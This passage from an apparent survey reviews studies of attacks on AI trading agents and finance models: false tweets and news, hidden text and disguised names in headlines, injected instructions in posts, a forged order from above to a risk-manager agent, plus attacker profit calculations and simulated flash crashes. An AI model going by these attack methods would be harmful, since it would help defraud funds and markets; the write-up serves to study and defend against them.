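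With one such tweet, the better of two attack methods changed 16% to 20% of forecasts, depending on the model, while random word changes altered 5% to 12%. Allowing more tweets and more words helped only a little. The attack was much more effective when the false tweet replaced the original, presumably because the genuine text no longer counteracted it.

They also simulated an investor who put $10,000 into the shares that one model expected to rise. After about two years, the investor had $3,200 less with the attack than without it. The strategy seems to have lost money even without the attack, ending at 75% of its starting value, compared with 43% under attack, so a serious fund would not have used it. The researchers attacked only correct forecasts, which a real attacker could not identify until the next day. They also gave the attacker full knowledge of the model, left out days on which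 prices hardly moved, and assumed that every false tweet would reach the model.

Follow-up work remains limited. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of trustworthy AI in finance, describes a 2022 study that attacked neural networks used to forecast stock prices and a 2021 study that fooled models by changing a few transaction records. It finds that neither approach yet includes an effective defence. *Targeted Manipulation* (2025) says research on attacks against financial price series is still at an early stage and that most of these attacks ignore whether the altered data would look believable.

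### Why prices cost more to falsify than text

Xie and colleagues assumed that nobody could tamper with the numerical inputs, because these come from public records. Both price experiments show that tampering is possible, but numerical inputs are still harder to tamper with than text. Anyone can post about a company for free, and a reader may need hours to establish that the post is false.

The attacker has to trade to change a real price. Suppose sellers are offering 40,000 shares at prices spread evenly between $50.00 and $50.50. An attacker who wants the price to reach $50.50 must buy them all, for about $2 million. If the attacker later sells them at an average of $50.00, they lose $10,000, and the price may have stayed up for only a few minutes. Other traders profit by selling to anyone who pays too much, which pushes the price back down. Each trade also leaves a record with a broker.

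Falsifying a copy of the price avoids this expense but requires a break-in, and the true price is still available from other suppliers. *Targeted Manipulation* adds that changes to a price series are easier to notice than changes to an image. An attacker can instead place orders that rarely lead to trades, which Goldblum and colleagues found to be cheap, but these mainly affect models that predict only seconds ahead. False text is a greater threat to a fund that holds shares for months.

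### The attacker's accounts

None of the three experiments calculated an attacker's profit. Suppose a hypothetical attacker bets $4 million on a fall in the stock that the invented fund holds, then plants a false story, and the fund's agent sells $15 million of the stock. If the sale pushes the price down 1%, the bet gains $40,000. Preparing the attack and placing the bet cost $15,000, leaving a profit of $25,000.

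Suppose the attacker also faces a penalty of $500,000 if the authorities catch them. With a probability of detection p, the expected profit is $25,000 − p × $500,000. On average, the attack earns $15,000 at p = 2%, breaks even at 5%, and loses money above that. Detection here means that someone identifies the attacker and can punish them. A fund that notices a false story in time saves its own money, but it does not impose the penalty.

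The calculation also assumes that the attack always works. If it works only some of the time, the expected gain before costs is $40,000 multiplied by the probability of success. Even with no risk of detection, this would not cover the costs if the success rate were below 37.5%. At the 16.8% that Xie and colleagues reached against one model, the attacker would lose an average of about $8,300 per attempt.

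Reusing an attack can change this result, because most of the $15,000 might go on building a substitute model, which the attacker needs only once. Ten successful attacks, each with a 2% risk of detection, would bring in $400,000. The chance of getting caught at least once is about 18%, so the expected penalty is about $91,000. After subtracting that and the $15,000, the attacker keeps about $294,000 on average. The risk would probably rise with each attempt, because a regulator can see the same account profiting before the same kind of sale. But an attack that looks unprofitable if used once may still be worth preparing if it works reliably and on many funds.

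A saboteur, such as a dismissed employee, a rival or a foreign government, may want the fund to lose money or its clients to lose confidence in it, even without the $40,000. In the earlier example of the zeroed parameter, the fund lost an extra $1.5 million, which would be worth $150,000 to a saboteur willing to pay 10 cents for each dollar the fund loses. After $15,000 in costs, the attack is worthwhile as long as the probability of detection is below 27%.

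Sabotage also requires less skill, since any wrong decision may be enough, and it leaves no suspicious bet for regulators to trace. But a wrong decision does not always lose money. A fund that sells for a false reason benefits if the share then falls anyway, and in the tests by Na and colleagues the attack that changed the most decisions typically cost the portfolio nothing. A saboteur may therefore have to wait for a day when a mistake would be expensive, or create such a day. Wang and Saxena point out that an attacker can deliberately set off the market shock that an agent handles badly. Fines and prison deter only people the authorities can reach. A foreign government's hackers may face almost no penalty, so they would have to weigh only the cost of the attack and the chance that it fails.

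## Controlled experiments on trading agents

Since December 2025, at least six studies have tested agents that read the news, remember the previous day's decision and choose what to do next, or similar systems. The early attacks on price models did not involve such agents. The studies share a basic design. A simulator gives the agent some money and takes it through a period of market history one day at a time, showing it only prices and news dated up to that day. The simulator records each of the agent's trades at the historical price. The researchers then repeat the run with one change, such as a false news story, and attribute any difference in decisions or returns to the attack.

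These experiments need a clean run, with no attack, because trading strategies can lose money anyway. In the tweet experiment by Xie and colleagues, the attack cost a $10,000 portfolio $3,200, a little over half of the total loss. Without the clean run, readers could have attributed the whole loss to the attack.

Runs with and without an attack are hard to compare because language models can answer the same question differently each time. Na and colleagues repeated part of their experiment three times with the models set to vary as little as possible, and the attack success rates still differed by 4.2 points on average between repetitions. A gap of a few points between two attacks is therefore weak evidence that one works better. The runs with and without an attack also continue to diverge after the first changed trade, because the agent now holds different shares and a different amount of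 cash. A small attack can therefore have a large effect months later, partly by chance.

### One day of altered headlines

*Adversarial News and Lost Profits* (Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov, 2026) tests how much an attacker could do by altering one company's headlines on one day. The target is simpler than a full trading agent. A neural network forecasts the next day's price from the last 50 days of data, and FinBERT, a small language model trained on financial text, scores each headline from −1 to +1. A program combines the two and then buys, bets on a fall, or stays in cash. The system traded ten large US stocks with $1 million for 14 months from February 2024 and earned 19.22% after trading costs. A version that used only prices earned 7.9%, so a fund would be reluctant to stop using the headlines.

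Both attacks left the headline looking normal to a human reader. One disguised the company's name so that the model did not recognise it and the system ignored the headline. This worked on 99% of about 6,000 headlines. The other added hidden negative text, which made the model classify good news as bad or bad news as good in 66% of cases.

The system averages news scores over seven days, so one attacked day affects the signal for a week. On 1 August 2024, for example, the hidden text lowered the average score of nine headlines about Nvidia from about +0.50 to −0.89. This drop lowers the seven-day average by 0.20.

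The researchers reran the 14 months for every combination of stock and day, around 8,000 attacks. Disguising the name lowered the final return by 3.67 percentage points on average, and the hidden text lowered it by 3.18. The worst attack, on headlines about Tesla on 28 February 2024, cut the return by 17.7 points, nearly all of the system's profit. An attack on Nvidia headlines one day later raised the return by 4.58 points, the best result for the fund. The average attack left the system with a return of about 15.5%, so its owner, who would never see the clean run, would have had little reason to suspect anything.

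The 3.67-point loss is surprisingly large for an attack on one day's headlines about one stock in ten. Rizvani and colleagues explain that one wrong trade moves money between stocks, which changes later trades and makes the runs drift apart. For the disguised names, losses made up about 91% of the total movement, whereas pure luck would have produced roughly equal gains and losses. Part of the loss could still come from disturbing an unusually good run. Goldblum and colleagues and Nehemya and colleagues compared their attacks with random changes of the same size, and a similar comparison here would show how much damage a harmless edit does.

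The researchers then replaced FinBERT with nine other models. o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers, resisted best. It usually recognized the disguised names, and that attack changed its return by only 0.5 points on average, compared with 2.0 for the newer GPT-5 and 3.9 for FinLLaMA, a model adapted to finance. But without an attack, o3 earned 16.8% and FinLLaMA 19.5%. If these figures held in future, with at most one attack in 14 months, a fund would expect to earn more with o3 only if it put the chance of an attack above about 79%. However, the 2.7-point difference comes from one backtest and may well be luck, in which case choosing o3 would not lower the fund's expected return.

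The system-level results for these nine models are weaker evidence than they look. For each model, the reported share of days on which the disguised names affected trading almost exactly matches the model's loss of accuracy in recognising companies, so the two figures are hardly separate measurements.

The study also provides rare evidence from asset managers through a survey of 27 finance professionals, of whom 12 worked in asset management and 8 at hedge funds. A third of respondents considered it very realistic that manipulated news could mislead an AI system into a wrong trade, and another 56% considered it somewhat realistic. The sample is small, and the researchers chose whom to invite. Most respondents said that data providers such as Bloomberg prepare the news their models use, and Rizvani and colleagues consider tampering inside such a provider unlikely. A fund that collects headlines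 from websites itself is easier to attack. A simple filter that restored the disguised letters stopped the first attack every time, although an attacker could choose other letters.

### False news every day

*AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) automated the writing of the false news and kept up the attack for 60 days. The target agent traded bitcoin in March and April 2023. It had a memory and looked up relevant news before each decision to buy, sell or hold. The attacking system made small changes to real stories, such as altering a figure or a cause, or reversing the conclusion. It kept a rewrite only if the text stayed close to the original and a detector failed to flag it, and it favoured the kinds of change that had worked before.

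False stories made up 69% of what the agent retrieved, and 16 of its 60 decisions (26.67%) changed. Liu and colleagues call this the attack success rate, but they count any change, including one from "buy" to "hold" that the attacker may not have wanted, so it can't be compared directly with success rates for targeted attacks.

The attack barely changed the agent's return, which was 23.50% without it and 22.27% with it. Three general-purpose attacks, which the researchers adapted for comparison, changed between 9 and 13 decisions and raised the return, in one case to 52.73%. With so few decisions, the return depends heavily on which days' decisions an attack happens to change.

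*AutoRedTrader* also uses more than false news. One component rewrites the agent's own instructions, for example to make it overconfident or too afraid of losses, which an outsider who only publishes stories couldn't do. When the attack ran without that component, as it would for such an outsider, it changed 14 decisions, but the agent earned 39.36%, far more than with no attack.

Giving the agent a summary of recent price patterns reduced the number of changed decisions from 16 to 11. This defence is plausible because a story about a collapse should look odd if the price hasn't moved, but a difference of five decisions is weak evidence that it works.

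A much larger experiment suggests that invented news can be far more persuasive. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) covers more than 10,000 simulated decisions on 15 stocks, using invented events such as the arrest of a chief executive. The invented news had an average success rate of 62%, while attacks on the agent's control plane, the part of a system that directs what it does, reached only 14%. The invented stories worked because they had the same marks of credibility as real news, so a filter that looks only at the text can't block them without also blocking real news. The study recommends checking where a story came from and limiting the size of the position an agent can take.

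In *TradeTrap*, Yan and colleagues ran agents on about 100 US stocks for one month. False news cut one agent's return from 11.59% to 5.26%. The agent still made a profit, as the attacked system in the headline experiment usually did.

### Tampering inside the system

*TradeTrap* also tested the attacks on tools, memory and account state described earlier. Small changes to one component could affect later decisions and lead to extreme concentration, runaway exposure and large losses. This happened both in agents that choose their own tools and in agents that follow fixed steps.

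Exposure can keep growing when a false account record hides the agent's own trades from it. In the earlier example, the invented fund's ledger showed only half of its $40 million holding, so the agent bought another $20 million. If that happens on a Monday and the ledger never updates, the agent buys the same amount every day, and by Friday the fund holds $140 million, or 28% of its assets, in one company. Each order is an ordinary size, and the agent's arithmetic is correct. False news alone can't cause this repeated buying, because the agent stops when it reaches its target. But to falsify the record, an attacker must first get into the fund's tools or records, which is much harder than publishing a story.

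Na and colleagues compared attacks from outside and inside on the same system, which is organised like a trading firm. Language models fill all the roles: analysts summarise prices, company accounts, news and social media, researchers argue for and against buying, a trader proposes a decision, and a risk manager makes the final one. This part of the study used GPT-4.1 and its smaller version. The system made one decision a day on each of five assets (Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia, Tesla and bitcoin) for 61 trading days in early 2026.

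The table gives the attack success rate separately for attempts to cause a sale and attempts to cause a purchase. The last two columns show the effect on a $100,000 portfolio of changing a single day's decision, averaged over the two kinds of attempt.

| What the attacker changed | Success, sell | Success, buy | Average change in final value per attempt | Median change per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
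| 10% of news articles | 21.8% | 19.1% | +$4 | $0 |
| 10% of social media posts, by adding hidden instructions | 29.8% | 24.0% | −$30 | $0 |
| One researcher's instructions | 41.9% | 53.3% | −$60 | $0 |
| The trader's instructions | 18.0% | 13.8% | +$40 | −$85 |
| The risk manager's input, by adding a false order from above | 95.5% | 98.9% | −$43 | $0 |

The risk manager was the weak point because nothing checked its decision. The system combined enforcing limits with deciding, so one false message could disable both. Attacking the trader was much less effective, perhaps because an uncompromised risk manager still acted after it. That attack also worked differently, so the experiment doesn't isolate the reason. A position limit in ordinary software after the risk manager would at least have capped the damage.

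Publishing more false news was a poor substitute for this access. Raising the share of false articles from 10% to 40% increased the success rate for purchases from 19.1% to 28.4%, and raising it to 80% increased the rate only to 30.6%. All three rates are well below the 62% in *Fake News, Real Crashes*. The two experiments used different agents and stories, and Na and colleagues took their stories from a small set of templates, so 20% may be low for an attacker who writes a convincing story for the occasion.

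The effect of false articles also depended heavily on which trades the agent already favored. They caused it to sell Tesla on 56% of the eligible days but to buy it on only 5%. Without them, the agent never chose to buy Tesla during the period. For Microsoft, which the agent usually chose to buy, false articles caused a sale on 10% of the eligible days and a purchase on 55%. The Microsoft purchase figure is based on only 22 days, but in general an attacker will find it easier to push an agent that is undecided or already leaning toward the trade the attacker wants.

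### Why a changed decision may cost nothing

The attack on the risk manager changed almost every decision it could, yet the median successful attack cost the portfolio $0. This is largely because a changed decision can leave the simulated account's holdings the same. The account is always either fully invested in an asset or fully in cash. "Buy" does nothing if it is already invested, "sell" does nothing if it is already in cash, and "hold" never does anything.

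Suppose the account bought Apple on Monday and would have held it on Wednesday, but an attack turns Wednesday's "hold" into "buy". The attack counts as a success, but the account has no cash left, so the simulator records no trade. The median doesn't show how many successes were of this kind, but a median of zero means that no more than half of them reduced the final value.

Other attacks only delay a trade. If the agent would have sold on both Wednesday and Thursday and the attack changes Wednesday's decision to "buy", the account sells a day later. With $100,000 invested, the delay costs $1,000 if the price falls 1% and earns $1,000 if it rises 1%. The effect is larger when the attack causes a trade that the agent doesn't soon reverse, such as a sale just before a long rise. A few such trades can determine the average, which is how attacks on the trader could produce an average gain of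 $40 even though the typical successful attack lost $85.

The test also assumes that the attacker acts on one day and that all other decisions stay the same. A sustained attack did more damage in a second part of the study, where Na and colleagues attacked simpler systems for the whole period and compared returns with those from buying and holding each asset. Without an attack, the best system beat that benchmark by 12.27 points. False news pushing it to buy reduced its lead to 0.27 points, and hidden instructions in posts left it 0.11 points behind. The three other systems lost between 1.45 and 6.46 points.

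The best system had chosen "hold" on 96% of days. It presumably spent much of the quarter in cash while the assets fell, and the attack pushed it into the market, where it did about as badly as the other systems. The same false advice might have made it money in a rising market. This would also help explain the odd results for bitcoin, where some attacks doubled the agent's return. A change in decisions shows that an attacker has some control over the agent, but the resulting loss depends on how prices move afterwards.

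Changed decisions and returns don't fully measure how much an attacker could profit from the fund's trades. An attacker who has bet on a fall gains if the fund's sale lowers the price, whether or not the sale hurts the fund's returns. But a decision to sell shares that the fund doesn't own produces no order, so the attacker gains nothing from it. The attacker needs to change the fund's orders and know how large they will be. To assess its exposure to this kind of attack, a fund should therefore measure changed orders and their value as well as changed decisions and returns.

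### Rising doses of false posts

A fund could divide the work among several agents so that one deceived agent doesn't decide alone. Sua, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Contagion on the Trading Floor* by feeding the same false social media posts to different designs. The agents used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to trade Apple shares from 1 November to 1 December 2021. In the basic design, three analyst agents read social media, company accounts and news, a coordinator combined their reports, and a risk controller checked the result.

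The false posts were either all negative about Apple or a random mix of positive and negative. The researchers varied the share of false posts among those the social media analyst read, from 15% to 75%, and averaged each result over five runs. Random posts raised returns by 1 to 2 percentage points. Negative posts lowered returns more as their share grew, and the largest additional drop came between 15% and 30%. This table shows the change in the month's return, in percentage points, when all the false posts were negative.

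| Design | 15% false | 30% | 45% | 60% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent reads everything | −5.2 | −5.6 | −5.7 | −6.2 | −5.4 |
| Three analysts, one coordinator | −0.6 | −3.2 | −3.6 | −4.3 | −4.4 |
| Three analysts, two coordinators | −0.3 | −1.4 | −2.2 | −2.4 | −1.4 |
| One coordinator argues for buying, one against | −0.5 | −0.6 | −0.1 | −0.6 | −1.3 |
| Three coordinators, each with a partly different task | +0.1 | −0.6 | −1.1 | −1.0 | −0.8 |

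The single agent had already suffered most of its possible loss when 15% of the posts were false. In the basic design with three analysts, the accounts and news analysts saw nothing unusual, and the coordinator's forecast moved only about half as far as the social media analyst's. In the last two designs, a further coordinator combined the competing views into a final decision, which limited the loss to at most 1.3 points.

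Sua and colleagues repeated the tests with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and concluded that the ranking of the designs was stable. This is true of the more elaborate designs but less so of the basic one. With Qwen, the basic design and the single agent both lost 4.7 points when 45% of the posts were false. At 75%, the basic design lost 6.1 points and the single agent lost 4.7. So one coordinator above three analysts may offer no protection once most of the posts are false.

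Apple's shares rose about 10% that month, so negative posts cost the agents money by keeping them out of the stock. In a falling month, the same posts might have saved them money. Sua and colleagues argue that adding stocks and months would mainly make the results more precise, but they also accept that a long falling market could produce quite different effects. The second view seems right. The paper reports only the differences between attacked and clean runs, so it's hard to tell whether a design lost less because it resisted the posts or because it held less Apple stock to begin with.

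### The trouble with a one-month Sharpe ratio

Sua and colleagues also report the Sharpe ratio, a common measure of return relative to risk. They calculate it by dividing the average daily return by the standard deviation of daily returns, then multiplying by the square root of 252, the approximate number of trading days in a year. In the basic design, negative posts lowered the ratio by about 6 once they made up 30% of what the analyst read. This seems like a huge drop, since a fund that maintained a ratio of even 2 for years would be exceptional.

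But the test period had only 22 trading days. Suppose an agent earns 0.2% a day on average over that period, with a standard deviation of 1%. Its annualised Sharpe ratio is 0.2 × 15.9, or about 3.2. Missing one day's 3% gain would reduce the ratio to about 1.3. Over 22 days, the standard error of an annualised Sharpe ratio is roughly √(252 ÷ 22), or 3.4, so a strategy with a true ratio of 1 could have a measured ratio of −5 or +7 for the month. Comparing two runs in the same month removes some of this noise because both face the same market, but the result still depends on which days the attacked agent happened to sit out.

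The Sharpe ratio can also rise when an attack lowers an agent's return. If the agent responds by holding less stock, its daily returns vary less, and the ratio rises if this variation falls proportionally more than the return. If the agent above earned 0.1% a day with a standard deviation of 0.25%, its return would halve but its Sharpe ratio would double to 6.3. Something similar happened when the researchers tested TradingAgents, the open-source system on which Na and colleagues based theirs. With 15% false posts, its return fell by 2.1 points and its Sharpe ratio rose by 7.8. Returns are the better guide here. Sua and colleagues themselves warn about short periods and check their conclusions against returns and volatility.

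### When a majority vote helps

Na and colleagues also found that dividing the work among agents made attacks less successful, but they found a way to bypass this protection. They tested four systems that used the same three analysts, covering prices, social media and news, but combined the analysts' reports differently. With GPT-4.1, 70% of attempts to cause a purchase succeeded against a single agent with the same information, compared with between 29% and 48% against the four systems. With Qwen3, a larger relative of the open model above, 88% succeeded against the single agent and between 60% and 82% against the four systems.

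The results for false news on GPT-4.1 show how much the direction of the attack matters.

| How the system reaches a decision | Success, sell | Success, buy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of the three analysts | 0.7% | 44.2% |
| Analysts revise their reports after reading the others', then one agent decides | 1.7% | 14.2% |
| Each analyst passes its report to the next, then one agent decides | 5.2% | 41.6% |
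| One agent reads all three reports and decides | 5.6% | 23.6% |

Majority voting was the best defence against false sales and the worst against false purchases. A deceived analyst needed one other vote to form a majority. Honest analysts almost never wanted to sell, so a false vote to sell usually lost. They wanted to buy more often. Of the days on which an attack could have changed the decision to "buy", at least one honest analyst already wanted to buy on 44.6%, and the attack succeeded on 44.2%, almost exactly as often as this explanation predicts.

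When the attacker controlled two of the three channels, the success rate for purchases rose to 68.7%, because two false votes outvote the uncompromised analyst. The rate stayed below 100% because a deceived analyst doesn't always vote as the attacker wants. Attacks that changed the analysts' objectives and started from the price analyst were especially unreliable, with success rates of 9.5% when one analyst was compromised and 12.9% when two were.

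Letting agents discuss their reports didn't always help either. With Qwen3, false news caused a sale in 29% of attempts when analysts revised their reports after discussion, compared with 17% when one agent read all three reports. The honest analysts may have adopted the false story from their colleague. GPT-4.1 showed the opposite pattern, so a fund can't assume that a design that resists attacks with one model will resist them with another.

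A vote among three agents also gives less protection if all three depend on the same source. Suppose the invented fund's three agents read news, social media and analysts' notes respectively. If a false report of an inquiry appears on a news site, people will repeat it on social media and the analysts may write about it the same day. The attacker has then reached all three channels with one story. The experiments with one compromised channel do not cover this case, because the other channels keep their genuine content from that day.

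### How close the tests come to a real fund

The studies differ in ways that affect how much weight their losses deserve. The table compares four of them.

| Study | Assets and period | Language models | Trading costs | Could the models know the prices? | What the attacker must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rizvani and colleagues | Ten US stocks, February 2024 to April 2025 | FinBERT and nine others, up to GPT-5 | Included | Some perhaps, but they only match and score headlines | Alter headlines about one company for a day |
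| Liu and colleagues | Bitcoin, March and April 2023 | Not named | None reported | Probably, if the model is recent | Publish false news daily and edit the agent's instructions |
| Sua and colleagues | Apple, November 2021 | GPT-4o mini, Qwen2.5-7B | Included | Yes | Get posts into the selection the agent reads |
| Na and colleagues | Four US stocks and bitcoin, January to March 2026 | GPT-4.1, Qwen3 | None | No | Publish articles and posts, or for some attacks edit instructions |

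All the named models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may resist these attacks better, but the experiment with headlines gives little reason to expect this. The hidden text reversed the scores of 40% of headlines when o3 read them and 86% when o3 Pro did. o3 Pro is a version of the same model that uses more computing time on each answer.

A model trained on text from after the test period may remember what happened to the price, even if the simulator hides it. This could bias the results either way. An agent that remembers Apple's rise in November 2021 may ignore false bad news, which makes the attack look weaker. It may also earn an unrealistically high return in the clean run, which makes the loss from the attack look larger. Na and colleagues avoided the problem by using only data from after their models' training ended. This requires older models, because a model released last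 month has hardly any market history after its training ended.

Trading costs are small for each trade but can exceed the losses measured in an attack. In the experiment by Na and colleagues, the attack on the risk manager lowered the final value by an average of $43 per attempt. If trading costs were 0.1%, an attack that caused an extra $100,000 sale and a repurchase of the same size would cost the fund $200 even if the price never moved. Leaving out trading costs therefore probably understates the losses from attacks that cause frequent trading.

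Most of the studies make assumptions about access that favour the attacker. Sua and colleagues don't test whether false posts would get past a fund's filters and into the selection its agent reads. A firm can check this by including its filters when it tests its own agent. Rizvani and colleagues let the attacker alter all of a day's headlines about a company, which may require breaking into a publisher or intercepting the feed. *TradeTrap* assumes the attacker has access to the tools and account records. The false articles and posts in the study by Na and colleagues demand the least of the attacker, and they changed between a fifth and a third of eligible decisions in the trading firm system. The attacker still has to supply a tenth of the items the agent reads. That may be easy for a small company with three articles a day and hard for Apple, but all of these stock experiments used large,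 heavily covered companies.

The simulators also replay old prices, so the agent's trades don't affect prices. That is reasonable for a $100,000 account, but for the invented fund's $15 million sale, the simulation leaves out the price fall that the attacker hopes to profit from and any response by other agents that read the same false story.

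## Simulated markets: when many firms use similar agents

Simulators that replay old prices can't show what happens when hundreds of agents sell the same stock at once. *Fake News, Real Crashes* warns that agents deceived by the same story would send their orders at the same time, but it uses this kind of simulator, so it can't estimate how many agents would cause a crash. To estimate that, researchers need a simulated market in which orders move the price.

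### From orders to prices

Wang and Saxena built a simple market of this kind as part of FARSIGHT, their study of the safety of trading agents. The market has one stock, with a true value of $100. In calm conditions, every 1,000 shares of net selling lowers the price by 40 cents. "Value traders", who know the true value, buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below that value.

If someone sells 200 shares a second, the price should therefore settle about $2.50 below $100, where value traders buy at the same rate. In the simulation, selling 120,000 shares over ten minutes, which is 200 a second, lowers the price by 2.6%. By the same reasoning, selling them in four minutes would lower it by about $6.25, so the speed of selling matters as much as the amount. The effect of each order also grows up to fivefold when prices are volatile, because traders then offer to buy less.

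### How alike language models trade

Many agents can trade badly without moving the price much if their errors cancel out. Suppose each of N agents makes errors with variance σ², and the average correlation between two agents' errors is ρ. The variance of their average error is

(1 − ρ)σ² ÷ N + ρσ²

Adding agents shrinks the first term but not the second. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) estimated the second term by giving seven language models 64 invented market situations. They removed the part of each model's trades explained by the gap between price and true value, then compared what was left. The variance was 0.021 for a single model and would not fall below 0.010 however many models were added, which implies a correlation of about 0.5 between models.

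The correlation was higher between more capable models, but whether two models came from the same company made no detectable difference. A fund that adds a second supplier may therefore get less variety than it expects. However, the seven models form only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them. The reported p-value of 0.001 is calculated as if the pairs were independent, so it probably overstates the certainty.

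*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found a similar pattern in markets where language models bet on the answers to questions. The correlation between agents' errors was 0.68 when they used the same model and 0.40 when they used different models. Ten agents were therefore equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters if they shared a model, and 2.2 if they used different ones. These results are for forecasting, and fund trading could differ.

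Agents' instructions also affect how similarly they trade. Wang and Saxena cite a stress test by Apte, *Do LLM trading agents herd?* (2026), in which shared prompts concentrated the agents' actions. Different instructions can have the opposite effect. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (2026) describes crypto agents that ran on the same model but followed strategies written by their users. The agents showed signs of herding, but 92.9% of trades fell in five-minute periods when agents were both buying and selling the same token.

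Even a varied set of models can produce one-sided orders if only some of them trade. *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow* (2026) simulates 15 agents, five from each of three model families. In one event involving layoffs, 40% of the active decisions shifted from families that mostly sold to a family that only bought. This shift accounted for 108 of the 109 orders by which the total changed. The number of models that firms use is therefore a poor guide to the direction of their orders.

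### When everyone reads the same commentary

Similar decisions can also make a market work better. Ross and colleagues simulated 100 rounds in which a stock's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. As language-model traders replaced traders who bought and sold at random, the price stayed closer to the true value. The models responded to gaps between the price and the true value, and their trades narrowed them.

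The researchers then gave each agent eight comments per round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. When all the traders were language models, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times its level when all the traders were random. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction 42% of the time, Claude Haiku 4.5 54% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 68%. With ordinary mixed commentary, all three traded in the right direction every time.

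This was an extreme test. In each round the agents saw eight falsehoods that all agreed, with instructions to trade on the lower value, and the worst results came from a market with no other traders to correct the price. Each market also contained only one language model, so the result shows how copies of one model respond to the same bad information and provides little evidence about the correlation between different models.

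### Fifteen designs and seven code releases

Wang and Saxena tested a single false headline instead. They first examined how academic trading agents would handle a crash or an attack. They selected 15 designs from 127 candidate papers, and two raters scored the designs on nine criteria. Four criteria cover noticing a crash, reacting quickly, limiting losses and recovering. The other five cover false news, injected instructions, misuse of tools, tampering with memory and the use of a compromised agent against others.

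No design got full marks on any of the four crash points, and 39 of those 60 scores were zero. A zero means only that the paper doesn't describe the control, so a working system might still have it. On security, 9 of 75 scores were full, in each case because the design left out what an attacker would exploit, such as a link to live trading. No paper described a way to stop trading without waiting for the language model. TradingAgents, the most widely used design, took more than four minutes per decision even in its fastest configuration. No paper described both recording where news came from and requiring a second source. The designs also had much in common, with 14 of the 15 reading news and 12 using OpenAI's GPT-4 family.

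The two raters worked separately, agreed on 126 of 135 scores, and settled the other nine by discussion. But when language models scored five of the designs, they disagreed with the human raters on 24 of 45 scores, including all ten for noticing and reacting to a crash. The checklist seems to leave more room for judgement than the human raters' agreement suggests.

Seven designs had an official code release. Claude Sonnet 5.5, an Anthropic model, read each release three times against the same checklist, and automated searches checked the most important parts of the code. The code scored the same as the paper in 39 of 63 cases, higher in 21 and lower in 3. Ten of the higher scores were because no release can send an order to a broker. All three lower scores were for QuantAgent, whose release lacks the risk agent and stop-loss that its paper describes. The model had seen the human scores, which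 may have influenced its own.

None of the seven releases enforced a stop-loss or position limit outside the language model. Two ran code written by the model on the user's computer without isolating it from the rest of the machine. These are research prototypes, so the findings matter most to someone who connects one to a brokerage account.

### How three models react to one headline

For the market simulation, Wang and Saxena needed to know how a typical agent responds to bad news. They gave each of three models 108 market situations and ran each situation three times. The model managed 300 shares and could buy, sell or hold. Half the situations included an unsourced report that the US securities regulator was investigating the company, much like the inquiry in the invented fund's example.

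DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold every time they saw the headline, and GPT-5.6 Luna sold 77% of the time. When the models sold, they nearly always sold the whole position. Luna and DeepSeek also usually sold when the researchers changed the headline to a chief executive's resignation or a cut in the company's forecast.

The models differed more when they saw only prices. Luna never traded. DeepSeek usually sold after a large fall if its position was already losing money. It did so in 89% of cases after a 6% fall. Gemini sometimes bought after falls and sometimes sold.

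All three also sold on a fake press release about the company Emulex that fooled the real market in 2000. Their memory of past hoaxes complicates this kind of test. Gemini sold in only 28% of cases when it saw the false 2013 tweet about an attack on the White House, which named Barack Obama, and many of its answers identified the hoax. When "the President" replaced Obama's name, Gemini sold in 96% of cases. A model's ability to recognise old hoaxes therefore does little to protect it against new ones.

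### Crashes with and without an attacker

The simulated agents made decisions with the probabilities measured in these tests. Each held 300 shares and decided once every four minutes, at staggered times. Wang and Saxena defined a flash crash as a fall of at least 5% below the true value within the simulated hour and ran each case 50 times.

Without agents, the false headline lowered the price by 0.1%. When the agents used DeepSeek, it caused a crash in 2% of runs with 100 agents, 92% of runs with 200, and every run with 300 or more. With 400 agents, the market crashed in every run, whichever model the agents used, and the price fell by about 9.6% on average. The agents' clients lost 5.2% of their holdings because the agents sold cheaply before the price recovered.

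Those 400 agents together held shares worth $12 million, less than the invented fund's $15 million sale. If the agents who saw the headline had sold at an even rate over four minutes, the price would have fallen by about 5.8%. The rest of the fall probably occurred because some orders happened to arrive close together and because each order moved the price more as it became volatile.

An attacker who had bet on a fall could profit without breaking into any of the agents. In the earlier example, a $4 million bet gained $40,000 from a 1% fall, against $15,000 in costs and a $500,000 penalty if the authorities caught the attacker. A 9% fall would bring in $360,000 if the attacker could close the bet at the lowest price, but closing such a large bet within minutes would be difficult in a thinly traded stock. That gain would leave $345,000 after costs, so the attack would be profitable on average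 if the chance of being caught were below 69%, compared with 5% before. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) makes a related theoretical argument that adding agents that use the same model doesn't spread the risk, because it makes a single successful attack more valuable.

Agents could also worsen a price fall unrelated to an attack. In one test, another trader's rapid sale alone pushed the price down 9.2%, about as far as the US market fell in the "flash crash" of May 2010. With 400 DeepSeek agents selling into the decline, the price fell 17.3%. It fell 10.8% with Gemini agents and still 9.2% with Luna agents, which ignored price changes. The larger crash therefore depends on the DeepSeek agents' tendency to sell as the price falls.

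### Why the exchange pause missed the headline crash

US exchanges have an automatic pause called Limit Up-Limit Down. In the simulated version, the price can't move more than 5% from its average over the previous five minutes. If it stays at that limit for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes.

The pause did not start in any of the 300 headline runs, which covered all three models with 200 or 400 agents. The agents' orders arrived over about four minutes, so the five-minute average fell along with the price. If a price falls steadily from $100 to $92 in four minutes, its average over the last five minutes is $96.80. The lower limit is 5% below that, at $91.96, so the stock has lost 8% without reaching it.

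The pause did start about twice per run during another trader's larger sale, but 400 DeepSeek agents still deepened the fall from 9.2% to 12.9%.

### What an order freeze and hard limits changed

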